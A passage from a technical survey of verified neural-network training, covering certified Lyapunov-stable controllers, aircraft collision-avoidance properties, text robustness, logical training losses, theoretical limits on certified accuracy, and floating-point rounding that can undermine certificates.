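The table compares Lipschitz-bounded networks and smoothing with the ReLU networks of the previous sections.

| | ReLU network with a verifier | Lipschitz-bounded network | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of the guarantee | the network | the network | the vote over noisy copies |
| Usual distance | ℓ∞ | ℓ2, or ℓ∞ for SortNet | ℓ2 |
| Certainty | proof | proof | chosen confidence, often 99.9% |
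| Computation per certificate | about two passes for intervals, up to 1,000 seconds for branch and bound | one pass | thousands of passes or more |

The two kinds of proof assume exact arithmetic, which rounding on real hardware can violate.

A Lipschitz-bounded network is the natural choice for a system that must respond quickly and certify each output, if its lower accuracy is acceptable. Smoothing suits tasks where a large existing model is much more accurate than any network built for certification and there is time to run it thousands of times per input. Smoothing and orthogonal layers guarantee little against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly, so the remaining options in that case are SortNet and the ReLU networks trained with interval bounds.

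## Controllers, collision avoidance and other specifications

Most of the certificates described so far cover one image and its close neighbours. A network that controls a machine needs a guarantee for every state the machine may be in. The guarantee also has to hold over time, because each action changes the state the network must respond to next.

### Stability as falling energy

At each time step, a controller reads the state x of a system (for example, the angle and speed of a pendulum) and chooses an action u(x). The physics of the system then determines the next state:

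x⁺ = f(x, u(x)).

The controller should bring the system to an equilibrium, a state the system stays in once it gets there, such as a pendulum balanced upright. The standard way to prove that it does, due to Aleksandr Lyapunov, uses a function V that behaves like energy. V is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and every step must lower it.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, write the specification as

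for all x in B with V(x) < ρ: V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and x⁺ is in B.

B is a box of states, ρ is an energy limit and κ is a small positive number. The states in B with energy below ρ form the region of attraction. The condition covers only one step, but the next state has less energy and still lies in B, so the condition applies again at every later step. After n steps, the energy is at most (1 − κ)ⁿ times its starting value.

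In a simple example, the state is a single number x and x⁺ = 1.2x + u, so without control the distance from the equilibrium at 0 grows by 20% per step. The motor limits u to between −1 and 1, and the controller sets u to −0.7x, clipped to that range. Let V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.1. The controller halves the distance at every step as long as |x| is at most 1.43. Beyond that, the motor runs at its limit and, for positive x, x⁺ = 1.2x − 1. This is at most 0.9x as long as x is at most 3.33, so the specification holds with ρ = 3.3. Starting from x = 3, the state moves to 2.6, 2.12, 1.54, 0.85 and so on towards 0. From x = 5 upwards, the motor is too weak for any controller to bring the system back.

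### Training on counterexamples

For larger systems nobody can guess a suitable V, so researchers train V together with the controller. They need a single number that measures how badly a state violates the specification. Shi and colleagues use

g(x) = min{ρ − V(x), violation at x},

where the violation adds the amount by which V(x⁺) exceeds (1 − κ)·V(x) to the distance by which x⁺ leaves the box. The violation is never negative. So g(x) is at most 0 exactly when the state has too much energy for the specification to apply or the violation is zero.

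Until recently the usual method was a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. Search B for states where g is positive, with PGD or an exact solver.
2. Train the controller and V on these states.
3. Repeat until the search finds nothing, then run a verifier on the whole of B.

This is adversarial training with a different loss, so it too stops once no counterexamples remain, however loose the verifier's bounds are. In the one-number system, V(x⁺) is at most 2.6 and 0.9·V(x) is at least 2.34 for all states from 2.6 to 3. Interval bounds therefore allow a violation of up to 0.26, although no state in that range violates the condition.

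Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, add that the loop typically needs specially designed starting weights. Yang and colleagues (2024) used such a loop to get the best earlier result for the hardest system discussed below, and the final verification took 8.9 hours.

### CT-BaB

Shi and colleagues train on bounds instead. A bound over the whole of B would be hopelessly loose, so their method, CT-BaB, brings branch and bound into training:

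1. Divide B into a grid of boxes, about as many as one training batch holds.
2. Compute an upper bound on g over each box. The method uses linear bounds, with intervals for the hidden layers, as in CROWN-IBP.
3. Penalise every positive bound, and update the controller and V together.
4. After each pass through the boxes, cut every unproved box in two, along the dimension that gives the lowest loss.
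5. When training ends, pass the final boxes to α,β-CROWN, which splits them further until it has proved the specification on all of B.

Some states are much harder to prove than others, so it is important to split only where needed. In the one-number system, intervals prove the range from 1.5 to 1.9 in one piece. The range from 2.6 to 3 has the same width, but the motor is barely strong enough there, and intervals prove it only after two rounds of splitting divide it into four pieces.

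The loss also includes the violation at the worst state that PGD finds in each box, to remove obvious counterexamples quickly. This term has a weight of only 0.0001. At small radii, the mixed losses for image classifiers instead put nearly all the weight on the attack. They need to do this to avoid overly loose bounds, because splitting a perturbation set with thousands of dimensions into small enough boxes is infeasible.

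Without an extra term, training could satisfy the specification by making V larger than ρ almost everywhere. The region of attraction would then shrink to almost nothing, making a proof about it worthless. CT-BaB therefore samples random states from B and counts how many have V below ρ. If the fraction is below a target, a penalty lowers V at the sampled states. The earlier loop also had a term for the size of the region, but a designer had to choose suitable states for it with the help of a classical controller.

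The table compares Yang and colleagues' loop with CT-BaB. A planar quadrotor is a drone that moves in a vertical plane. With "output feedback", the controller doesn't receive the true state. The drone measures distances with four lidar beams, and a second network estimates the state from these distances. Errors in this estimate count as additional inputs, so the proof has to cover them too.

| System | Inputs | Verification time, loop / CT-BaB | Training and verification, loop / CT-BaB | Volume of proved region, loop / CT-BaB |
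|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 33 s / 1.8 s | 8.9 min / 1.7 min | 239 / 505 |
| Inverted pendulum, output feedback | 4 | 94 s / 5.3 s | 8.8 min / 11.9 min | 6.3 / 12.2 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h / 49 s | 1.2 h / 1.5 h | 3.3 / 54.4 |
| Planar quadrotor, output feedback | 8 | 8.9 h / 0.8 h | 9.0 h / 2.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ / 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the last row, verification is 11 times faster and the proved region 164 times larger, but both improvements are smaller than these figures suggest. The verifier needed only 0.8 hours because it started from the boxes that training had already cut. When it started from the whole of B, it had not finished after 12 hours. Training took two hours instead of a few minutes, so the total time fell by a factor of about three, and for the quadrotor with full state information it rose slightly. Li and colleagues, two of whom also worked on CT-BaB,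 report a fivefold speed-up in verification for the planar quadrotor.

The region's volume is 164 times larger, which in eight dimensions makes it about 1.9 times as wide in each. It still fills only about 0.1% of the box B, although the penalty's target was 10%. But 0.1% of the volume corresponds to roughly 43% of the box's width in each dimension, so the drone can still start a fair distance from its equilibrium. Every start inside the region is proven to lead to the equilibrium, which is a much stronger guarantee than a larger region without a proof would give.

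The proof assumes that f describes the system exactly. Shi and colleagues take the drone's mass, its dimensions and the lidar readings as known, and their equations do not include gusts of wind. Proofs are also difficult very close to the equilibrium, where both sides of the energy condition approach zero and even a slightly loose bound prevents a proof. Li and colleagues therefore allow the condition to be violated by up to 10⁻⁶ in an example with κ = 0.1. Such a proof shows that the energy falls to about 10⁻⁵, but not that it reaches zero.

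The number of inputs is a harder limit. For the eight-input quadrotor, training began with 44,032 boxes, which is fewer than four intervals per dimension, and ended with more than 20 million. Training had by then proved 94% of them, and the verifier examined 2.7 billion further pieces to settle the rest. With 20 inputs, halving every dimension once would produce more than a million boxes. The controllers also have only eight neurons in each hidden layer. Shi and colleagues suggest that future work could reach larger systems by splitting on the networks' internal activations as well as on their inputs.

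### Aircraft collision avoidance

The ACAS Xu networks, which Katz and colleagues verified in 2017, have only five inputs, and their specifications concern one decision at a time. According to Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, engineers had computed a table of the right manoeuvre for every situation. At about 2 gigabytes, the table was too large for many unmanned aircraft, so the engineers trained 45 small networks to approximate it, and these networks can make errors that the table did not.

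One of the ten standard properties concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching. It applies when all of these conditions hold, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800,
- the intruder's direction is within 0.06 of straight ahead,
- the angle between the two headings is at least 3.10, so the aircraft fly almost exactly towards each other,
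- the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 and the intruder's at least 960.

In that case, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the highest score. At least one of the four turns has to score higher, so this is another property with "or", like the rule for the robot in the first section. The property does not specify which turn is right, so the network has to learn that from data.

After ordinary training, 36 of the 45 networks violated at least one property that applied to them. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) lists 34 of them as violating the same property.

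Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019) presented an early method of training for such properties, called abstraction refinement-guided training (ART). It bounds the network's outputs over whole regions of inputs and adds a "correctness loss" for any violation the bounds allow. It also splits the regions during training, much as CT-BaB did five years later. A correctness loss of zero proves the property, but training may never reach zero.

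Leino and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, report that ART made all 45 ACAS Xu networks satisfy their properties. The new networks gave the same advice as the old ones on about 94% of 5,000 random test points per network. Some disagreement would be desirable, because the old networks were sometimes wrong. But the nine networks that were already safe changed just as much, so most of the disagreement was a side effect of the training. The original table is not public, so it is unknown how many of the changes made the advice worse.

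ART did less well on a second task, in which a network predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The specification had 500 robustness properties around chosen inputs. The ordinary network provably satisfied 328 of them and the ART network 481, but accuracy fell from 99.9% to 96.8%.

Later work applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error. *Trainify* trains a network on a finite set of coarse, abstract states and uses counterexamples to refine those states during training.

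None of the properties above guarantees that two aircraft following the advice will stay apart. That requires a proof about their motion, as for the quadrotor. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) combines verification of the network with an earlier proof about how aircraft move, and applies this to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. It reports an unsafe case in which a network advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then reverses to a descent at that rate. Whether an advisory is dangerous can depend on the one before it, and a property of a single decision does not cover this unless it includes the earlier advisory.

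### Word substitutions

In 2019, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia and colleagues) and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang and colleagues) extended interval training to text classifiers. For a film review, the specification might be that the classifier's verdict stays the same when any number of words are replaced by their listed substitutes. If each word in a 20-word review has four substitutes, there are 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion, too many to test one by one.

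A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the perturbation set for a word's position can be the smallest box that contains the lists for that word and all its substitutes. Intervals then pass through the network as they do for images.

The box contains many points that are not words. If two permitted words have the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), a neuron that adds the coordinates gets 1 for either word, but the box allows anything from 0 to 2. Running the first layer on each permitted word and keeping the lowest and highest results avoids this particular error. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem as part of an "embedding gap" between the objects a specification is about and the numbers a network processes. Verifiers usually treat even a yes-or-no input, coded as 1 or 0, as the interval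 from 0 to 1, so they must also prove the property for meaningless values such as 0.005. The proofs remain sound, but some true properties become impossible to prove.

### Losses derived from logical rules

DL2, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, automatically turns a large class of logical formulas into training losses. Cordeiro and colleagues call such losses the weakest form of training for a property.

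Chevallier and Whyte (2022), in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, show both what these losses can achieve and where they stop. Their rules concern the path of a robot over time, and the translation goes roughly as follows:

- "a is at most b" becomes max(0, a − b),
- "always" becomes the maximum over all time steps,
- "or" becomes the minimum of the alternatives.

Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.1 from an obstacle, and its distances at three steps are 0.3, 0.12 and 0.07. The steps contribute 0, 0 and 0.03, so the loss is 0.03. Smooth versions of the maximum and minimum make the loss differentiable everywhere.

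Chevallier and Whyte used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that, as the smoothing vanishes, the loss tends to zero if and only if the path obeys the rule. They then generated the training code from the proof. They took this care because the code for the earlier work they built on defined "not equal" differently from the published definition and omitted the loss for "until".

Their theorem covers the loss on one given path. It does not guarantee that the trained network will produce a good path from every starting point. Their evidence for that comes from experiments, in which the network learned to avoid obstacles and to patrol. Logical losses in general have the same limitation. During training, they can check a rule that starts with "for all inputs" only on sampled inputs or on inputs found by an attack, and either method can miss a failure, as PGD did on the network with the hidden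 dip. Training with a logical loss therefore counts as verified training only if a verifier proves the rule afterwards.

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that methods that compute bounds handle fewer kinds of rule. This is partly because researchers haven't tried more kinds. Li and colleagues argue that many properties of controllers can be reduced to the sign of one expression over a set of states, so changing the property takes only a few lines of code. But a bound that is easy to write down may still be too loose to train on.

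ul Abdeen, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Neural Networks under Input-Output Specifications*, restrict the weights instead of adding a loss. Their specification requires every input in one ellipsoid to produce an output in another. The set of all weights that satisfy it has a complicated shape, so they rewrite the network in different parameters and find a simpler, convex set that lies entirely inside it. Every network in the convex set provably meets the specification. Training that stays in this set is verified training in the full sense, but it may exclude better networks that also comply, and the method covers only networks with one hidden layer.

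### Layers that enforce a rule

A final layer can also correct the network's output whenever it breaks a rule. For example, a rule might require that a robot's score for "right" not exceed its score for "left" when there is an obstacle on the right. If the network produces 3 for "right" and 1 for "left", the layer returns the nearest permitted pair, 2 and 2. This correction is called a projection. The rule then holds for any weights, including random ones, so no verifier has to analyse the rest of the network.

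For more complicated rules, ul Abdeen and colleagues note, such a layer has to solve an optimisation problem every time the network produces an output. Leino and colleagues avoid this by restricting themselves to rules about the order of the scores. Their layer works like this:

1. Check which rules apply to the current input.
2. If the scores already satisfy them, leave the scores alone.
3. Otherwise, find an order that satisfies all the rules and keeps as much of the original order as possible.
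4. Rearrange the scores accordingly. If the rules contradict each other, return no answer.

The highest-scoring class stays the same whenever at least one permitted order of the scores keeps it first. Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties have the required form. The tenth does not, because it limits the size of a score rather than its rank.

With this layer, all 45 ACAS Xu networks satisfy the nine properties and agree with the original networks on 100% of the test points, compared with about 94% for ART. The agreement is perfect partly because the random test points evidently included no case where the layer needed to change the original network's advice. Any such change would have counted as an error, since the labels came from the original networks. The layer added 0.26 milliseconds per decision. On an image classifier with 24 million parameters, which is far too large for ART, it added 0.82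 milliseconds.

For rules of this kind, the layer is clearly the better choice. It never fails to converge, works with networks of any size, and leaves the output unchanged where no rule applies. That last property is also a weakness, because the layer misses errors just outside a rule's range. If a network wrongly reports "clear of conflict" at a distance of 1,790 feet, the layer corrects it, but not at 1,810 feet, where the written rule no longer applies.

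The layer also needs access to every value the rule uses. Robustness around a new image depends on the network's outputs for many inputs, so a layer that receives one input at a time cannot check it. The energy condition for a controller depends on a single state, but to enforce it, a layer would have to predict the next state and search for a permitted action at every step. Far from the equilibrium, there may be no permitted action. In the one-number system, for example, no correction to the output helps once x has passed 5.

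Leino and colleagues attached their layer to networks that were already trained, so their guarantee did not come from training. Because the layer is differentiable, a network could also be trained with it and learn to need fewer corrections. That would be verified training by structure, as with the Lipschitz-bounded networks of the previous section, but they left it to future work.

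## Whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable

Verified networks misclassify more ordinary images than other networks of the same architecture. This may be because the specification conflicts with the data, the bounds suit only a restricted kind of network, training fails to find good weights, or the networks and datasets are too small.

For *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network in several ways. The table shows clean accuracy after ordinary training, adversarial training with EDAC, and training with MTL-IBP, which mixes attacks with interval bounds.

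| Dataset and radius | Ordinary | EDAC | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.51% | 98.74% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 89.18% | 78.82% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.95% | 54.28% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.79% | 35.97% |

Adversarial training is meant to satisfy the same specification, but the resulting network doesn't have to be verifiable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it lowers clean accuracy by about 2 points, and MTL-IBP lowers it by another 10. At 8/255, adversarial training lowers it by 12 points and MTL-IBP by another 25. In all four settings, the adversarially trained EDAC network also withstands attacks on more test images than the MTL-IBP network does. Unless the attacks miss many failures, most of the loss therefore comes from making the network verifiable rather than from making it robust.

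### When the specification conflicts with the data

A specification can lower accuracy even for an ideal classifier. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those between 0.44 and 0.56 belong to class A, and the rest belong to class B. An adversary can move an input by up to 0.1.

A classifier that labels every input correctly has a clean accuracy of 100%, but it isn't robust within 0.1 of the points where its answer changes. This excludes every input from 0.34 to 0.66, so its certified accuracy is at most 68%. A classifier that always answers B is right on 88% of the inputs and robust on all of them.

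No classifier can have a certified accuracy above 88%. To be robust at even one input of class A, it would have to predict A on an interval at least 0.2 wide, and at least 40% of all inputs could then not be certified. Reaching the highest certified accuracy therefore lowers clean accuracy by 12 points, however good the bounds and the training are. If a gap wider than 0.2 separated the two classes, a classifier could be robust without losing any clean accuracy.

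In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) try to measure this conflict on real data. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve, and it is above zero whenever the same input can belong to more than one class. Their example is a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog.

They then blur the data by moving each example to a random point in its perturbation set while keeping its label. They prove that blurring can never lower the Bayes error, because one guess for a mixture of inputs can't be right more often than a separate best guess for each. A classifier that is robust at an input is right at every point in its perturbation set, so the share of inputs that any classifier fails to certify is at least the Bayes error of the blurred data.

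Moons and Chan are artificial datasets with two inputs each. Blurring with a radius of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% on Moons and from 5.39% to 9.66% on Chan. On Chan, the most likely class in a central region changed. The same would happen to class A above if its interval were narrower than 0.1.

Zhang and Sun calculate a stricter upper bound by finding the most likely class at every point of the blurred data and counting every input near a boundary between classes as uncertifiable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this gives a maximum certified accuracy of 67.49%. The highest figure they knew of was 62.84%, from 2023. AD-CERT has since reached 65.08%, so if the bound is correct, certified accuracy can improve by at most another 2.41 percentage points.

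### Doubts about the cap

The formula behind the 67.49% describes the classifier that is best on blurred data, so it does not give a true limit, since another classifier may be more robust. In the example with classes A and B, blurring leaves the most likely class unchanged everywhere, so the formula counts the inputs from 0.34 to 0.66 as lost and gives a cap of 68%, but the classifier that always answers B has a certified accuracy of 88%.

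The estimate for CIFAR-10 is also fragile. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every training image and adds up the bumps in each class to estimate its distribution. With 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions, the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on the width of the bumps. Zhang and Sun estimated the Bayes error of the original images by a different method, which gave between 3.1% and 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, so the change of method may explain part of the jump to more than 32% on CIFAR-10.

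Adversarially trained networks are further evidence against the cap. The best one in Bunzel's survey withstands four attacks on 75.28% of the CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 8/255, four times the radius for which Zhang and Sun calculated their cap. If the cap is correct, those attacks missed failures on nearly 8% of all test images. That is possible, but it would be a large error for such widely used attacks.

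Zhang and Sun also discuss the objection that the classes in real datasets are well separated. They reply that when several people relabelled the CIFAR-10 images, their labels differed on more than a third of them. This disagreement is good evidence that the Bayes error is above zero, but weak evidence about robustness, which depends on whether the most likely label changes when each pixel changes by at most 2/255. People can hardly see a change that small.

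One way to reduce the conflict between robustness and accuracy is to require a classifier to be right on most of the perturbation set instead of all of it. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) finds that the Bayes error still limits the accuracy of such classifiers, but the limit corresponds to full robustness on a much smaller perturbation set.

### How close interval bounds can come

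Interval bounds are usually far too wide on an ordinary network, but a different network that computes the same function can have much better ones. For example, these two formulas agree for every x:

1 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 1 − max(0, x)).

For x between 0 and 2, the true outputs range from 0 to 1. Interval propagation gives −1 to 2 for the first formula and exactly 0 to 1 for the second, because the outer ReLU cuts off the impossible negative values.

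Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that such a rewriting is always possible, up to a small error. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any error δ above zero. Some ReLU network then has interval bounds that differ from the true minimum and maximum of f by at most δ, on every box in the region. The construction works roughly like this:

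1. Cut the range of f into thin horizontal slices, each at most δ/2 high.
2. Lay a fine grid over the inputs. For each slice, build small networks called bumps, each of which outputs 1 on a block of the grid where f lies above the slice and 0 a short distance outside the block.
3. Add up the bumps for each slice and clip the sum at 1, so that its interval always stays between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply each clipped sum by the height of its slice, and add the results to the minimum of f.

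On any box, slices well below the minimum of f contribute exactly their full height, and slices well above the maximum contribute exactly 0. Only about two slices at each end of f's range on the box can make the bounds too wide, each by at most δ/2.

It follows that if a network is robust on certain test images, there is another network that makes the same predictions and can be certified on those images with intervals alone. If the EDAC network in the first table is as robust as it appears under attack, then an interval-certifiable network with the same clean accuracy exists. Interval bounds therefore do not limit accuracy if the network can be as large as necessary.

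The drawback of this construction is its size. For CIFAR-10, a grid with only two cells per dimension has 2³⁰⁷² cells, or more than 10⁹²⁴. Baader and colleagues leave open whether a cleverer construction could need far fewer neurons, and they offer no way to train such networks. An earlier result, cited in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021), shows that converting an existing network is NP-hard in general.

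### Why interval bounds cannot be exact

The same three researchers wrote both papers, but the main result of the 2021 paper seems to contradict the universal approximation theorem. The result concerns three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle point in one class and the outer two in the other. A classifier could be robust at each point for every radius below 1, but Mirman and colleagues prove that there is no ReLU network for which interval bounds can certify robustness at all three points for every such radius.

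The function 1 − |x| shows the difficulty. It is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside, so it classifies all three points correctly and robustly. As a network, it is 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x). When x ranges from −a to a, each ReLU lies between 0 and a, so the interval lower bound is 1 − 2a, while the true minimum is 1 − a. The interval bound is too low because it is computed as if x could be positive in one ReLU and negative in the other. Intervals therefore certify the middle point only for radii below 0.5.

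The general proof starts by assuming that a network has interval proofs for every radius below 1. The network's output then changes sign at −1 and at 1, so it must be 0 at both. Mirman and colleagues show that if a network gives the same output at two inputs, the interval bounds on some box strictly between them contain that output. The bounds on some box strictly between −1 and 1 therefore include 0, so the assumed proof for that box fails.

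The two theorems are compatible because one allows a small error and the other doesn't. At a radius of 0.99, the function 1 − |x| is at least 0.01 around the middle point and at most −0.01 around the outer points. A network that approximates it with δ = 0.005 has interval bounds with the right sign around all three points. The same holds at a radius of 0.999 with a smaller δ and probably a larger network, but no single network works for every radius below 1.

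The result of Mirman and colleagues only rules out guarantees for boxes that grow until they touch, whereas the benchmarks use one fixed radius. It is therefore hard to accept their view that the result explains the low accuracy of verified networks.

Their second theorem applies only to networks with a single hidden layer. If points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating classes, and the radius α is at most 1, no such network can have interval proofs for 2/α + 5 or more of these points (rounding 2/α up). With α = 0.5, nine points are too many, although such a network can be robust on all of them. The function must bend again at each change of class, and in a single layer the slopes that produce these bends accumulate towards the ends of the line. Interval analysis adds up the sizes of these slopes without letting any cancel, so the bounds become too wide at one of the end points. Two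 hidden layers are enough to avoid this limit, according to earlier work that Mirman and colleagues cite.

### Limits of tighter relaxations

Linear relaxations that treat each ReLU separately can be no more precise than the tightest convex set around the ReLU's graph, a limit that Salman and colleagues described in 2019. For inputs between −1 and 1, this set is a triangle. It contains the point with input 0 and output 0.5, although the true output is 0. Any convex set around the graph must contain that point, because it lies halfway between two points on the graph, (−1, 0) and (1, 1). On many of the networks that Salman and colleagues tested, even the triangle left a large gap between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

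This barrier concerns networks that already exist. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) ask whether a function can be rewritten as a network whose bounds are exact for every input box. For functions of one input, tighter relaxations help. Intervals can be exact for every piecewise linear function that only rises or only falls, but not for |x|. The triangle relaxation can also be exact for every convex one, including |x|.

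With two inputs, even the triangle cannot give exact bounds for a function as simple as the maximum of x and y. If the function is written as y + max(0, x − y) and both inputs are between 0 and 1, the triangle's upper bound is (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that no other way of writing the function as a ReLU network makes the triangle exact on every box. This is surprising because the maximum never falls when an input rises, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range. As with intervals, the theorem only excludes exact bounds. The triangle is at least as precise as intervals, so its bounds can also come as close to exact as desired on a large enough network.

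Multi-neuron relaxations consider several ReLUs together. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that these relaxations can't give exact bounds for every network either, even if they treat a whole layer at once. In the paper's example, two inputs between −1 and 1 pass through a layer of two ReLUs with outputs u₁ and u₂, and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. One permitted input gives (2, 0) and another (0, 2). A convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), which no permitted input produces. The final output there is 0, so the relaxation's lower bound can't exceed 0, although the true minimum is 1.

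The error of multi-neuron relaxations can provably be arbitrarily large, and considering any fixed number of layers together doesn't remove it. However, adding a moderate number of well-chosen neurons can make the bounds exact without changing the function the network computes, which is impossible for relaxations that treat each ReLU separately. Splitting the inputs into smaller regions can also make the bounds exact. Multi-neuron relaxations therefore don't limit which piecewise linear functions a verifiable network can compute, but they require much more computation than the bounds used in training today.

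### What tuning, size and data have changed

Suitable networks exist in principle, but training sometimes fails to find them, as the hBox experiment described earlier shows.

Better tuning has recovered much of the accuracy lost on TinyImageNet. Kaulen and colleagues retuned SABR and narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between it and ordinary training from 17 points to 7, while also raising its certified accuracy. They tuned on the test images, which probably inflated the new figures, but hardly by enough to explain a gain of 10 points.

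Some of the reported loss also comes from tuning choices. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the tuning for *CTBENCH* raised SABR's certified accuracy from a published 62.84% to 63.61% but lowered its clean accuracy from 79.24% to 77.86%. Kaulen and colleagues found settings that improve on both published figures. Even so, ordinary training gives a clean accuracy more than 9 points higher, and at 8/255 the difference is about 36 points.

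The benefit of larger networks and more data appears to depend on the type of network. Doubling the width of an interval-trained network hardly changed its certified accuracy, while Lipschitz-bounded networks gained more from larger size and from generated training images.

Adversarial training has gained the most from larger networks and more data. At 8/255, the seven-layer EDAC network has a clean accuracy of 78.95% and withstands attacks on 42.48% of the test images. The best network in Bunzel's survey is about 15 points higher on the first measure and 33 points higher on the second. The two networks differ in more than size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, but it does make it unlikely that the specification itself forces clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 down to 55%. Whether verified training would gain as much from larger networks and more data is unknown, and its small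 gains from extra width are not encouraging.

### The undecided part

The only loss of accuracy proved unavoidable comes from the specification, when classes overlap or lie too close together for the chosen radius. This loss grows with the radius, and once an adversary can turn every image into the same grey, no classifier can do better than guess. The size of this loss on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 or 8/255 is unknown, but the results of adversarial training suggest that it is much smaller than the present gap in accuracy.

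At least some of the accuracy loss comes from current training methods, since better tuning has already removed part of it. Whether the rest is avoidable depends on how large a network must be to combine high accuracy with bounds that a verifier can compute in reasonable time. None of the theorems establishes this size. If it grows exponentially with the number of inputs, much of the remaining loss is unavoidable in practice, even though a suitable network exists by the universal approximation theorem. If moderate growth is enough, the obstacle is finding the right weights, and better training could still remove most of the loss.

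## What a certificate leaves uncovered

Verified training sacrifices some accuracy for a proof that a mathematical function satisfies a stated property on a set of inputs. A certified network can still fail in use if the hardware computes a slightly different function, the verifier has a bug, an input lies outside the set, or the property is not what people want from the network.

### Rounding

Most verifiers treat weights and neuron values as real numbers, but computers usually store them in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds after every operation. Single precision (float32) keeps 24 digits, so one rounding changes a number by at most about 6 parts in 100 million. Half precision (float16) keeps 11, so the change can reach 5 parts in 10,000.

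Rounding errors can grow large enough to erase a margin. Suppose a network adds 1,000,000 to a margin of 0.03 and later subtracts it. In exact arithmetic, the margin is still 0.03. But float32 numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so the sum rounds to 1,000,000 and the subtraction leaves a margin of 0.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can invalidate a complete verifier's certificates. They darkened test images until the verifier only just certified them, then searched the perturbation set for an input that the network classified differently when run. They tested 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with five standard convolution implementations and found such an input in 82 of the 320 cases, including at least one for each implementation. Because the images were at the very edge of what the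 verifier would certify, this rate does not apply to ordinary certificates.

An incomplete verifier, CROWN, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its loose bounds acted as an accidental safety margin. Murray (2026) found in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that the looseness of Lipschitz certificates does not always give such protection. In float32, three image classifiers had false certificates at ℓ2 radii between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In float16, the radii were thousands of times larger, from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³.

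These radii are still far below the 0.14 to 0.3 that researchers report for these classifiers. At the reported radii, a search around the certified test images found no false certificates in float32. It did find some after Murray altered the weights so that large numbers cancelled, much as in the example above. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For an altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of the total.

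Rounding is a minor concern for an honestly trained float32 network at the usual radii, but a serious one when the network comes from an untrusted supplier, who may have chosen the weights to deceive the verifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes hidden faults that several leading verifiers failed to detect. These faults appear only at a certain precision or when the hardware adds numbers in a certain order.

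Murray restores soundness by subtracting the possible rounding error from the margin. The ordinary check, that the margin exceeds its Lipschitz constant L times ε, becomes

m(x) − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where m(x) is the margin that the computer reports, E₁ bounds its rounding error, and E₂ bounds the rounding error at every input within ε of x. Both terms are necessary because the Lipschitz constant applies only to exact margins. The proof therefore goes from the computed margin at x to the exact one, from there to the exact margin at the neighbouring input, and finally to the margin computed there.

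The guarantee holds if no value grows too large for the format, the activation function adds no rounding of its own (ReLU doesn't), and the hardware follows the standard rounding rules. The table shows certified accuracy in float32. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision before deployment and used measurements from that run to tighten the error bounds.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
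|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because the error bound grows with the length of the input vector, which is about 200 times the radius on that dataset. In float16, where rounding matters most, the method is sound but certifies nothing.

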